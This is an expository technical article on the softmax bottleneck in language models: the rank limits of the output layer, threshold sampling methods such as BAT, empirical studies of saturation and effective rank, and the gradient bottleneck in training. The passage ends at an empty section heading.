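Consider the context "The farm has one cat and two dogs, and today the vet came to see the". The next word is likely to be "cat" or "dogs", while "cats" and "dog" should be rare. Now suppose that the step from singular to plural is the same for both animals, so that w_cats − w_cat = w_dogs − w_dog. The four rows form a parallelogram, and in every context the logits satisfy

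z_cat + z_dogs = z_cats + z_dog.

Exponentiating both sides gives p_cat × p_dogs = p_cats × p_dog. If "cat" and "dogs" both have probability p, the probabilities of the two wrong words, "cats" and "dog", multiply to p², so they sum to at least 2p. The four probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so p is at most 0.25. The model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over all four words, and improving the layers below would not change that.

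The parallelogram argument is consistent with the top-m results, by which four dimensions are enough to single out any two tokens, because it depends on how the rows are arranged. Four points in three or more dimensions need not lie in one plane, and the polynomial construction never puts four rows into a parallelogram. The weakness is therefore specific to particular matrices, and a wide model can avoid it.

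Training may still produce a near-parallelogram, since a shared plural direction helps a model generalize. Let r = w_cat + w_dogs − w_cats − w_dog, which is zero for an exact parallelogram. To give "cat" and "dogs" probability 0.49 each and "cats" and "dog" 0.01 each, the model needs h · r = 2 log 49, or about 7.8. If r has length 0.1, h must have a component of 78 in that direction. The final normalization limits the length of h, and a large component in one direction also shifts the logits of unrelated tokens. Whether this is a problem in practice depends on the trained W. Basri and Jacobs's experiments on trained matrices provide some evidence that enough freedom remains for the most likely tokens.

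No arrangement of the output matrix's rows lets every large set of tokens have higher logits than all other tokens. Radon's theorem states that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. For the rows of d + 2 tokens, this means that a weighted average of one group's rows equals a weighted average of the other's, so no hidden state can give every token in the first group a higher logit than every token in the second. The smaller group has at most d/2 + 1 tokens, which is why Zucchet and colleagues' condition of d ≥ 2k cannot be improved when the vocabulary is much larger than d.

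### Complete rankings

Ranking all V tokens correctly is a stricter requirement. For each pair of tokens, the hidden states that give them equal logits form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line if d = 2. With V = 4 and d = 2, there are six pairs, and their six lines divide the hidden states into 12 sectors, each with its own ranking. Four tokens have 24 possible rankings, so no hidden state can produce the other 12. Grivas and colleagues note that some rankings are always missing when d is below V − 1. As long as the rows of W are in general position, their values affect which rankings are possible but not how many.

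Almost all rankings of tokens by probability are out of reach for models of realistic size. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens, which can be ranked in about 10^214,000 ways. These tokens form about 1.26 billion pairs, and each pair defines a plane in the model's 768-dimensional hidden space. A standard bound on the number of regions these planes can create limits the model to at most about 10^5,100 rankings. But most rankings differ only in the order of tokens that hardly ever occur, so the number of missing rankings is a poor measure of the quality of the model's text.

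### Errors in the tail

The tail of a distribution consists of the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very small probability. A sampler rarely draws any particular one of them, but their combined probability matters. If a model gives unsuitable tokens a total probability of 1% at every step, a text of 500 tokens has a 99% chance of containing at least one.

Most users sample with truncation, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a given total probability. Other methods remove tokens whose probability is below a threshold, which can be constant (ε-sampling) or depend on how spread out the distribution is (η-sampling).

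Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give conditions under which a threshold removes every impossible token. Suppose the model assigns every token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. The total probability it takes from tokens is then at most 1 − e^(−δ), so no token can gain more than that. Any token with a model probability above this threshold must therefore have a true probability greater than zero.

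The condition is very strict at the thresholds people use. For a threshold of 0.002, the model must never give a token less than 99.8% of its true probability. A threshold also cannot keep a good token while rejecting a bad one to which the model assigns a higher probability.

Finlayson and colleagues use W to make finer distinctions. They assume that the model has found the hidden state that minimizes the cross-entropy with the true distribution p*. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to h is zero, which works out to

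Wᵀp̂ = Wᵀp*,

where p̂ is the model's distribution. In words, the average of the rows of W, weighted by the model's probabilities, equals the average weighted by the true ones. This gives only d equations for V − 1 unknowns, so many different true distributions would lead the model to the same output. If token i has a positive probability in all of them, it must be a possible continuation. If some of them give it zero, its probability in the model's output may be an artefact of the bottleneck.

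Their method, basis-aware threshold (BAT) sampling, combines this condition with the threshold. It draws a token i from the model and then uses linear programming to look for a distribution p that satisfies three requirements:

- pᵢ = 0
- Wᵀp = Wᵀp̂
- pⱼ ≤ e^δ p̂ⱼ for every token j

If such a distribution exists, the method rejects the token and draws again.

Finlayson and colleagues illustrate this with three tokens and d = 1. The rows of W are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, the model's probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and e^δ is 1.9. The distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) has the same average row as the model's and stays within the limits, so token 1 might be impossible and the method rejects token 1. Without token 2, any distribution over the other tokens would have too low an average row. Without token 3, token 1 would need a probability of about 0.78, above its limit of 0.63. The method keeps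 tokens 2 and 3, even though token 3 is only half as likely as token 1. A plain threshold with the same δ would be 0.47 and keep only token 2.

After "Taylor", GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, gives "Swift" a probability of 0.43 and "Hanson" 0.0017. The fragment "Sw" gets 0.0022, probably because its row is similar to the row for "Swift". BAT sampling with an η threshold rejects "Sw" and keeps "Hanson", whereas ordinary η-sampling and nucleus sampling do the opposite. But BAT also rejects the surnames "Lee" and "Martin", since a rejection only means that the method found no proof that the token is possible.

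The full linear program took about a minute per token, even with a commercial solver. Finlayson and colleagues cut this to about a second by replacing the d columns of W with its 20 most important singular directions. Dropping equations can make the method reject more tokens, but it never accepts a token that the full program would reject. Tokens above the threshold need no check, so the average time was about 0.1 seconds per token.

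For the evaluation, four sizes of GPT-2 continued 5,000 passages of web text. The researchers scored the results with MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. They set the parameters so that BAT and ordinary η-sampling rejected the same share of tokens in human text. With the parameters that suited ordinary sampling best, no method won at every size. With stricter truncation, BAT scored higher at all four:

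| MAUVE score, strict truncation | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η-sampling | 85.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| BAT with η threshold | 87.8 | 92.2 | 88.4 | 89.6 |

Human judges saw less of a difference. They preferred BAT in 43% of pairs and η-sampling in 38% at one setting, and 48% and 47% at a stricter one. The MAUVE score rose as the researchers added more singular directions to the linear program, which is better evidence that W itself is responsible. They conclude that the bottleneck causes significant errors in next-token distributions.

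That conclusion assumes that every hidden state h is optimal for its context. Most long contexts appear only once in training, so a real model can meet this condition only approximately, and the method cannot separate errors due to rank from errors in h. The method also worked poorly with nucleus thresholds, and the version with a constant threshold rejected every token for some passages.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that truncation may explain why developers have seen little need for output layers of higher rank. Truncation removes a different set of tokens in each context, which breaks the linear structure of the outputs. As they added contexts, the rank of GPT-2 XL's log-probabilities levelled off at the model's width of 1,600, but the rank after truncation kept growing well beyond that. Truncation can hide errors in the tail from readers of the generated text, but it doesn't affect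 the training loss, which is computed from the full distribution.

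## How much the rank limit costs in practice

How much the bottleneck adds to the training loss depends on how many dimensions are needed to represent the next-token distributions of real language, and on how closely a model can approximate them with fewer.

### Three arguments that language is high-rank

Nobody can compute the rank of A for a natural language, but Yang and colleagues give three reasons to think it could be as high as the vocabulary size.

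The first argument for a high rank in "Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" (Yang et al., 2018) is that the next word depends strongly on context. After "north", an article on international politics may continue with "korea" or "korean", whereas a textbook on American history probably won't. But this dependence doesn't require a high rank. Suppose that each token's logit is the sum of one term for the previous word and another for the topic. With 300 previous words and 200 topics, there are 60,000 contexts, which can all have different distributions. Yet 500 dimensions are enough, because every row of logits is the sum of one of 300 word vectors and one of 200 topic vectors. "Korea" gets a high probability when the previous word and the topic both favour it. The rank has to be higher only if words and topics interact in ways that a sum can't express, and the "north" example doesn't show how common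 that is.

Yang and colleagues also argue that if the rank were low, people could build every meaning by adding and subtracting a few hundred basis vectors. They know of no such basis in linguistics or cognitive science. This is weak evidence that the rank is high, since any subspace has infinitely many bases and none needs to consist of recognizable concepts.

The third reason is stronger and comes from experiments. Their mixture of softmaxes, which escapes the rank limit, had a lower perplexity than an ordinary softmax. A mixture could help for reasons unrelated to rank, so they also tested it on a task with no bottleneck, predicting single characters in Wikipedia text reduced to letters and spaces. With only 27 symbols and hundreds of dimensions, an ordinary softmax can produce any distribution. The mixtures scored 1.49 or 1.50 bits per character on the test set, no better than the ordinary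 model's 1.49. This supports the explanation based on rank, but predicting letters differs from predicting words in other ways. For example, a mixture can assign its components to different topics, which is probably more useful for choosing words than for spelling them.

### Why exact rank is a poor measure

Estimating A from a corpus doesn't settle the question, because sampling noise alone can give a matrix full rank. Suppose that three tokens are equally likely in every context. The centred log-probabilities are then all zero, and the true rank is 0. Now suppose that we observe two contexts 90 times each, and the tokens follow the first context 33, 28 and 29 times and the second 27, 34 and 29 times. The centred logarithms of the estimated probabilities are

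| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| context 1 | 0.098 | −0.066 | −0.031 |
| context 2 | −0.101 | 0.130 | −0.029 |

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the estimated rank is 2, the highest possible for three tokens. More observations would shrink the entries but would almost never make the rows exactly proportional. The singular values are more informative than the rank. They are about 0.20 and 0.05 here, while both nonzero singular values were 2.08 in the earlier example, where three contexts each favoured a different token with probability 0.8.

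The error that remains in the best rank-d approximation is a better guide to the rank limit's practical effect, but its size depends on how one measures it. Squared error on the log-probabilities is a poor choice for corpus counts because most of them are zero. Replacing the zeros with small numbers makes the result depend heavily on the numbers chosen.

Cross-entropy, which training minimizes, avoids this problem. Ganea and colleagues prove that the lowest cross-entropy a given W allows in one context equals the highest entropy of any distribution with the same average row of W as the true distribution. The bottleneck therefore raises the minimum cross-entropy in that context by the difference between this value and the entropy of the true distribution.

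For example, suppose d = 1 and three tokens have the rows 0, 1 and 2 in W, with true probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The average row, weighted by these probabilities, is 1. The uniform distribution has the same average and the highest possible entropy, so it is the model's best prediction. Its loss is 1.099, compared with 0.949 for the true distribution, which means a perplexity of 3 instead of 2.58. Adding a second column to W with entries 0, 1 and 0 would also fix the probability of the middle token at 0.10. Only the true distribution satisfies both conditions, so the excess loss would fall to zero. In general, an extra column either lowers the minimum excess loss or leaves it unchanged.

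### Fitting the distributions of a real corpus

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, estimated the dimensionality of language from counts of five-token sequences in three corpora. Each row of their matrix held the next-token probabilities after one four-token context. The error of the best approximation halved at 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions and became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000.

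These figures describe probabilities, whereas the bottleneck limits the rank of log-probabilities, so they do not establish that language needs far more dimensions than models have. The difference is especially large for rare contexts. A context that occurs once in the corpus gives a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A thousand such rows with different next tokens have rank 1,000, and the best rank-500 approximation has a squared error equal to half their sum of squares. Yet a two-dimensional output layer can approximate all thousand distributions as closely as desired by placing the tokens on a circle, as in Godey and Artzi's proof.

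*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tests the softmax layer itself, using the Pythia models and the Pile, the public text collection on which they were trained. The study counts which tokens follow each of 83,963 contexts from the Pile. These contexts are 1 to 64 tokens long and occur anywhere from once to more than a million times. Almost all contexts in a random sample would occur only once, so the study samples separately from groups with different lengths and frequencies.

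The study then fits a free hidden state for each context and a free matrix W to minimize the cross-entropy with the counted distributions. Both have width 2,560, as in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The hidden states alone contain about 215 million adjustable numbers. Any remaining error comes from the rank limit or from imperfect optimization.

The study compares the fit with trained models using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. The fitted distributions were much closer to the counts than those of the 2.8-billion-parameter model or even the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters. The rank limit therefore explains little of the distance between the trained models and the corpus.

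The result undermines the practical worry behind the high-rank hypothesis, at least for these contexts. The study goes further and concludes that the hypothesis does not hold. That is too strong for the hypothesis as Yang and colleagues stated it, because a matrix can have full rank and still have an excellent approximation of rank 2,560.

Many of the contexts were also easy for a low-rank layer. Their median entropy was 0.24, about that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07. The polynomial construction showed that 2,560 dimensions are in principle enough to set the probabilities of any 1,280 tokens. The distance also gives little weight to the tail, since a distribution can put 1% of its probability on entirely wrong tokens and be only 0.01 away.

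The sample is also far smaller than the training data, which required about 300 billion predictions. According to the study, its contexts occur about 254 billion times in total, but a few very common ones account for most of this. The mean is 3 million occurrences per context, and the median is 3,573. It is unclear whether a fit of the same rank would stay this good with many more contexts.

Not all of the trained model's distance from the counts is a failure. In the tenth of contexts where the 2.8-billion-parameter model was furthest from the corpus, the median context occurred only twice. The counts often put all the probability on one token, while the model spread it over many. The free fit is fitted to match even these accidents of the corpus, so being closer to the counts doesn't make it a better language model.

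But sampling noise can't explain the large distances for common contexts. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model's distribution was usually further from the counts when the next token was more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.81. One of these contexts, a fragment of Java code that declares a private text field, occurs 14,151 times. Its next token is about as uncertain as a choice among 311 equally likely tokens, but the model's distribution is as spread out as a choice among 1,000. The distance between the model's distribution and the counts is 0.79.

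Among common contexts with high uncertainty, where one would expect a bottleneck to matter, the model did better on longer ones, with a correlation of −0.70 between length and distance. Short and long contexts share the same W, so this suggests that much of the problem lies in the layers that compute the hidden state. The comparison isn't conclusive, because longer contexts may have distributions that are easier for W to represent.

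### Small models that get worse late in training

The strongest evidence that the rank limit hurts performance in practice comes from small models. Godey and colleagues studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and found that their loss on the Pile rose towards the end of training, which researchers call saturation. Their final losses were on average 8% higher than predicted by a trend fitted to larger models.

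Performance on other tasks got worse too. Pythia-160M's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 24.6 for the version with the lowest loss to 32.9 at the end of training. Its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6% to 73.4%.

The singular values of W changed at about the same time. In the smaller models, they gradually became more equal during training, as if the model were using all its directions about equally. Then one singular value suddenly grew much larger than the rest, and the loss rose. The final hidden states of models with up to 160 million parameters also began to point in similar directions. In larger models, the singular values were more stable and showed no clear trend. Godey and colleagues attribute saturation to the difficulty of mapping a narrow hidden state to distributions that require a high rank.

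To find the width at which the rank limit starts to hurt performance, researchers restricted the rank of the output matrix W in models that had already been trained, including Llama-7B and several from the Pythia family. They froze all the other layers and replaced W with the product of a V-by-r matrix and an r-by-d matrix, so that its rank could not exceed r. They then trained the new output layer on about 150 million tokens. Performance worsened noticeably once r fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model.

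Above that threshold, the low-rank matrix didn't have to match the original closely to give a good loss. In Pythia-1B, the loss began to worsen only when the best approximation of W at the allowed rank had a relative error above 0.6. In speech recognition, a low-rank output layer removed 30–50% of a system's parameters without increasing its word error rate, according to 2013 work by Sainath and others that Grivas and colleagues cite.

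The threshold of 1,000 is a rough guide. The frozen layers were trained with a full-width W, and a model trained with a narrower W from the start might learn hidden states that suit it. The experiment could therefore overstate how much a low rank hurts performance. It also doesn't measure how much a model would gain from an output layer wider than its hidden state.

The link between rank and saturation is less certain, because something else in Pythia's training could have caused both. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they could observe saturation only in Pythia, because no other model family in this size range had enough checkpoints saved during training. The final hidden states of GPT-2 small also pointed in similar directions, but those of the similarly sized OPT-125M did not.

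### Effective rank and performance

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested the proposed link by training 108 small models. The models followed the design of OLMo and had widths from 64 to 768 and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The researchers also varied the amount of training data, the batch size (the number of sequences per update), the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

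They measured the effective rank of W, which takes account of how evenly its singular values are distributed. If σₖ is the k-th singular value, let pₖ be its share of the total, σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ. The effective rank is then

exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ).

The effective rank is d when all d singular values are equal, and it is close to 1 when one singular value is much larger than the others. Kulkarni and colleagues divide the effective rank by d to compare models of different widths.

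The toy model's W has singular values of 1.73 and 1, so its effective rank is 1.93, or 96% of the maximum. If the singular values were 10 and 0.1, the effective rank would be 1.06, or 53%. The ordinary rank would still be 2, and the layer could produce the same set of distributions, but the hidden state would have to move 100 times as far in the weak direction as in the strong one to change the logits by the same amount. Low effective rank can make some distributions harder to reach without changing the limit that Yang and colleagues proved.

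Across all 108 models, those with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss (rank correlation −0.70). Most of this association disappeared when the researchers controlled for model size and training settings. The paper gives two values for the remaining correlation, −0.13 and −0.26, both weak. Effective rank also didn't improve predictions of loss that already used model size, computation and the amount of data.

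Models with a higher effective rank did not always have a lower loss. Among models with 28 million non-embedding parameters and a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80%. Larger batches consistently raised it, but the loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. The researchers suggest that frequent tokens dominate the updates in small batches and push many rows of W in similar directions. Weaker weight decay lowered the effective rank, yet the two smallest model sizes performed best with weak decay. Tying the embeddings in the smallest model raised its effective rank from 49% to 56% but also raised its loss slightly, from 6.68 to 6.78.

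Low effective rank did hurt performance when the researchers compressed the models by storing their weights with less precision. Some of the smallest models trained with weak weight decay had good losses before compression and very poor ones afterwards.

To test saturation directly, Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The only difference in architecture was that the OLMo model ran its attention and feed-forward steps one after the other instead of in parallel. Late in training, the Pythia model's loss rose as its effective rank dropped sharply, but neither happened in the OLMo model. Both models had the same width, so a narrow output layer cannot be enough to cause saturation.

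A second OLMo run used 8 billion tokens and small batches. Its effective rank fell far below the first run's, but more gradually than Pythia's, and the loss did not rise. So a low effective rank isn't enough to cause saturation either. The run used much less data than Pythia, but because its batches were small, it still made about 122,000 updates, compared with Pythia's 143,000.

Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's parallel attention contributed to the problem, though they did not test this separately. Their experiments don't rule out a role for width. A narrow layer might make a model more vulnerable to other causes of saturation, or raise the loss throughout training without making it increase at the end. The correlations can't test the threshold of 1,000 dimensions, because all 108 models were narrower than that.

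### Implications for wide models

Many current models are well above this threshold, with widths from 2,880 in gpt-oss to 7,168 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the result from the frozen models also holds for these models, the rank of their output layers is not a major source of loss. The free fit to the Pile also supports this conclusion, since with 2,560 dimensions it came much closer to the corpus than trained models did.

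One reason for caution is that current vocabularies are larger. Godey and colleagues used vocabularies of roughly 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, whereas gpt-oss has 201,088. Zucchet and colleagues' result for random matrices suggests that this matters only slightly, since the width needed to single out 100 tokens is only about 22% higher for gpt-oss than for GPT-2. But that result concerns the most likely tokens, and it doesn't show how much errors on less likely tokens add to the loss.

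These experiments also focus on which distributions an output layer can represent. A narrow layer could still slow learning even when it can represent the right distributions. Godey and Artzi investigated this possibility by restricting the output rank of models with 2 billion parameters.

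## What the output layer does to the training signal

Godey and Artzi argue that in nearly all language models, the output layer also restricts the signal that the hidden layers learn from. The error in a prediction consists of V numbers, one per token, but during training only d numbers pass back through W to the layers below. They call this a gradient bottleneck and conclude that it makes training less efficient, whatever the architecture of the hidden layers. Basri and Jacobs show that even a random W can give the most likely tokens accurate probabilities, but this doesn't rule out slower training, because their result concerns what the layer can produce and not how quickly the model learns to produce it.

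### From prediction error to hidden state

The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the model increases, and training moves the numbers in the opposite direction. If token y comes next, the loss for that prediction is

−log p_y = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y.

The derivative of the loss with respect to logit i is pᵢ for every token except y, the token that came next, and p_y − 1 for y itself. The logit gradient, g, is therefore the predicted probabilities minus the observed ones, which are 1 for y and 0 for every other token. After "Thanks for all the", the toy model predicted (0.212, 0.212, 0.576). If "fish" comes next, g is (0.212, 0.212, −0.424).

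The layers below can change the logits only by changing h. Since zᵢ = wᵢ · h, the chain rule gives

∂loss/∂h = Σᵢ gᵢwᵢ = Wᵀg.

In the toy model this is (−0.212, −0.212), so training moves h further along (1, 1), which raises "fish" the most. This vector is the only training signal that reaches anything below the output layer. The multiplication removes any part of g that is perpendicular to all the columns of W, and such directions span at least V − d of the V dimensions.

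W itself learns from the full error. The gradient for row i is gᵢh, so the update to W uses every entry of g.

### One update has rank at most 2d

For many contexts at once, the logits are HWᵀ. If one training step turns H into H′ and W into W′, the logits change by

H′W′ᵀ − HWᵀ = (H′ − H)W′ᵀ + H(W′ − W)ᵀ.

Each product on the right has rank at most d, so the change has rank at most 2d for any optimizer and any step size.

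If training could adjust the logits directly, the steepest small step would follow the matrix of logit gradients, which usually has a much higher rank. To prove this, Godey and Artzi consider tokens that are the only observed continuation of some context, as "earth" might be after "down-to-". If there are m such tokens, fewer than V, then choosing one such context for each token and keeping only those m rows and the m matching columns gives a square matrix. Each diagonal entry is p − 1 for some probability p, and the other entries in its row are positive probabilities that sum to less than 1 − p. A matrix is invertible if each diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the full gradient matrix has rank at least m. Training batches easily meet the condition, since nearly every context in a batch occurs only once and a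 few million tokens of text include most of the vocabulary.

The Eckart–Young theorem implies that an update of rank 2d misses at least the part of the gradient beyond its first 2d singular values. For a batch of 500,000 tokens, Godey and Artzi needed up to 30,000 components to reconstruct 99.9% of the logit gradient of Pythia-1B. But fewer than 1,000 components were enough to reconstruct 70% of it, and the model's width of 2,048 allows updates of rank 4,096. The rank limit alone would therefore allow a fairly good approximation.

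The bound also adds little to the original theorem. The logits have rank at most d both before and after the step, so their difference has rank at most 2d. The total change over a whole training run has the same limit. A model therefore never needs a change of rank above 2d to reach its final logits, though it may still reach them slowly.

### Eight models with different output ranks

To measure the effect on training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models that differed only in the output layer. They capped the rank of W at r, using the same factorization as in the experiments on frozen layers, and doubled r from each model to the next, from 32 to 4,096. Each model had the Llama 3 architecture with 6 layers, a width of 4,096, and 1.8 billion parameters excluding the output layer. The vocabulary had 49,152 tokens, and each model trained on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text.

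The model with r = 4,096 needed only about 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with r = 32 reached at the end, a 16-fold difference. Higher ranks also gave better results on six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks and on LAMBADA:

| Output rank r | Average benchmark score (%) | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 41.4 | 406.6 |
| 64 | 43.9 | 129.7 |
| 128 | 44.9 | 73.2 |
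| 256 | 47.2 | 47.9 |
| 512 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 48.5 | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 48.9 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 49.4 | 37.3 |

Almost nine tenths of the improvement in the benchmark score came between ranks 32 and 1,024. The last doubling of the rank added 0.55 points, which could be chance because each rank had only one run, and the two models were level after 5 billion tokens. The validation loss is better evidence for an effect at high ranks because the gaps between the models stayed consistent throughout training.

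*Gradient Bottleneck*, Godey and Artzi's notes on the released models, attributes any gap in performance to the gradient alone. The design doesn't support this, because lowering the rank r also shrinks the set of distributions that the model can produce. In the experiments on frozen layers, a rank below about 1,000 hurt performance even though those layers received no training signal. The 2-billion-parameter models follow much the same pattern.

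The 16-fold figure may also partly reflect a limit on the loss the model with r = 32 can reach, rather than slower learning. If that model was already near the lowest loss its output layer allows, further training would barely have improved it. Doubling the length of both runs would then have nearly doubled the ratio, even though neither model would have learned more slowly. Separating the two explanations would require a model that predicts with its full W but restricts the gradient sent to the layers below to r directions.

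### A language of repeated tokens

Godey and Artzi also designed a task that an ordinary output layer can easily represent. In their artificial language, SpamLang, each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated 64 times, so after the first symbol a model only has to copy. In principle, two dimensions are enough to give the correct symbol a probability near 1, and at the width they used, 576, the solution doesn't require extreme values. By a rough calculation, if the rows of W have length 1 and point in random directions, a hidden state of length 20 along the correct symbol's row gives a loss of about 0.0004, even with 131,072 symbols.

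In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer with 106 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 41 million tokens, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. With small vocabularies, the model trained well at most learning rates. As the vocabulary grew, the model became more sensitive to high learning rates, and with the largest vocabularies it did not converge properly at any learning rate tested. In samples from the trained models, the one with 16,384 symbols repeated its first symbol correctly, while the one with 131,072 symbols soon drifted to others.

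Besides changing the learning rate, Godey and Artzi tried tying the input and output embeddings, which should make copying easier, and changing the weight decay. None of these changes made much difference. With 32,768 symbols and a learning rate of 0.0001, the final losses in the embedding and weight decay trials were between 0.2 and 0.4, which corresponds to a typical probability of 67% to 82% for the right symbol.

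The test separates learning from representation better than the 2-billion-parameter models do, but changing the vocabulary size also changes the number of training sequences per symbol. Godey and Artzi note that even in the largest vocabulary each symbol occurs about 300 times, but those occurrences are grouped into whole sequences. The training run had 5,000 steps of 128 sequences, or 640,000 sequences, which is about 625 per symbol for the smallest vocabulary and only 5 for the largest. A model with untied embeddings has to learn from those five sequences which row of W belongs to which input.

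Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because the tied models also did poorly. With tied embeddings, a model that copies its input vector into h gives the right symbol the highest logit, even if that symbol never appeared in training. But the failure could come from some other difficulty in training. Varying the width while keeping the vocabulary and the number of sequences per symbol fixed would be a more direct test.

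In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) repeat their earlier task with the same width of 576. They report that an ordinary model reached 34% accuracy with a vocabulary of about 512,000, four times the earlier maximum. That accuracy is poor for such a simple task but far above chance, so the task is better described as "hard to learn" than as "unlearnable", the word used in the first paper's abstract.

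### How much of the gradient disappears

Godey and Artzi measured how much of the logit gradient the output layer loses in trained models. They split the gradient into a part that W can pass on and a part perpendicular to all of W's columns, and divided the norm (length) of the perpendicular part by the norm of the whole. On 10,000 web documents, the ratio was about 95% to 99%. They report this result for the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 model families. The ratio was lower in wider models. In OLMo-2-1B, it rose slightly during the first few billion tokens of training, then stayed roughly flat until it fell slightly near the end.

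If the lost part of the gradient has 95% of the full gradient's norm, the surviving part has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, because the two parts are perpendicular and their squared norms add up to that of the full gradient. If the lost part has 99%, the surviving part has 14%. These figures agree with the measured cosine similarity of about 0.1 to 0.3 between the full gradient and the surviving part, since for a perpendicular projection the cosine similarity equals the fraction of the norm that survives.

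The shape of W alone predicts losses of this size. If the columns of W pointed in random directions, the surviving part would have on average d/V of the squared norm. The following is a calculation from the dimensions in the first section, not a measurement:

| Model | Share of norm kept, √(d/V) | Share of norm lost, √(1 − d/V) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.98 |
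| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.24 | 0.97 |

The calculated losses are close to those measured in trained models. Godey and Artzi make the same point in the later paper, describing the loss as essentially determined by the ratio of d to V. The measurement therefore shows that training doesn't adjust W to keep the largest components of the gradient, but it isn't evidence that training damages the output layer.

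It isn't obvious that W should preserve the logit gradients. Consider V gradients, one for each token, that each have a single nonzero entry of 1. For any W with independent columns, trained or random, the squared norms of the parts that survive add up to exactly d, so the average is d/V. W can exceed this average on typical text only by keeping more of the gradient for frequent tokens than for rare ones. If d is 4,096, an output layer that gave each of the 4,096 most frequent tokens its own dimension would keep most of the norm, but the layers below would receive no signal about the identity of any other token.

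### Lost norm and lost information

In the toy model, the output layer removes most of the gradient's norm without losing any information. The columns of W are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both perpendicular to (1, 1, −1), and 94% of the norm of g lies in that direction. A step along the logit gradient would change the logits in proportion to (−0.212, −0.212, 0.424). Changing h instead gives (0.212, 0.212, 0.424), which is (−0.071, −0.071, 0.141) after centring. This centred change has the same direction as the first change and a third of its size, so a larger learning rate would make up the difference.

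In a real model, the constant that centring removes is only one direction among tens of thousands, so it explains almost none of the measured loss. Much of the information can also survive the compression there. Wᵀg equals the average row of W, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the row of the token that came next. In 4,096 dimensions, random rows of length 1 typically have dot products of about 0.016 in size, and among 128,256 such rows, the largest dot product with any given row is about 0.08. Rows that overlap this little usually make it possible to identify the token from the compressed gradient.

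Wᵀg is also the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state h. With W fixed, the discarded part of g describes logit changes that no change in h could produce. The practical harm therefore comes from how the logits change when training follows Wᵀg.

Using batches of 1,024 tokens, Godey and Artzi moved the logits by equal amounts in two directions, one along the logit gradient and the other along the change produced by updating the hidden states. The second direction lowered the loss by orders of magnitude less, though wider models did better. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, which have the same width, gave nearly identical curves, so the number of parameters doesn't seem to matter here.

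No language model could match the direct step used in the comparison. That step adjusts the logits of each context separately, which lowers the loss on the current batch but does not improve the model's predictions in other contexts. Some of the apparent inefficiency comes from the sharing between similar tokens that lets a narrow layer generalize.

Godey and Artzi examined which tokens the surviving gradient in GPT-2 would raise along with the correct one in the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." For "1907", these included nearby years, but also the fragment "metry". For "May", they included other months, which would make sense there, and "Might" and "Mayhem", which would not. In Llama-3.1-70B, the surviving gradient still pushed the correct token in the right direction, but the largest entries had shrunk and more of the norm lay in seemingly random entries for unlikely tokens.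 Godey and Artzi regard these entries as noise in the training signal. It is less clear how much the noise slows learning, since random errors partly cancel over many contexts.

### Why nonlinear output layers don't escape

Replacing the linear layer with a nonlinear one can raise the rank of the log-probabilities, but Godey and Artzi argue that it can't remove the gradient bottleneck. Suppose that the logits are any differentiable function f(h). The gradient that reaches h is then

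J(h)ᵀg,

where the Jacobian J(h) is the V-by-d matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the coordinates of h. It takes the place of W, and its rank is still at most d. No output layer can return more than d numbers to a vector with d coordinates.

This argument covers a single context but not a whole batch. A linear layer multiplies the gradients of all contexts by the same W, whereas a nonlinear layer's J(h) can differ between contexts. Suppose d = 1 and three tokens have the logits 0, h and h². A small change in h moves the logits in the direction (0, 1, 2h), which is (0, 1, 0) at h = 0 and (0, 1, 2) at h = 1. With a fixed linear layer, changes in h would move the logits of every context along the same line. The bound of 2d on the rank of an update therefore doesn't carry over to nonlinear layers. Godey and Artzi leave open whether some nonlinear layers would compress the gradient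 less harmfully.

### A second path for the gradient

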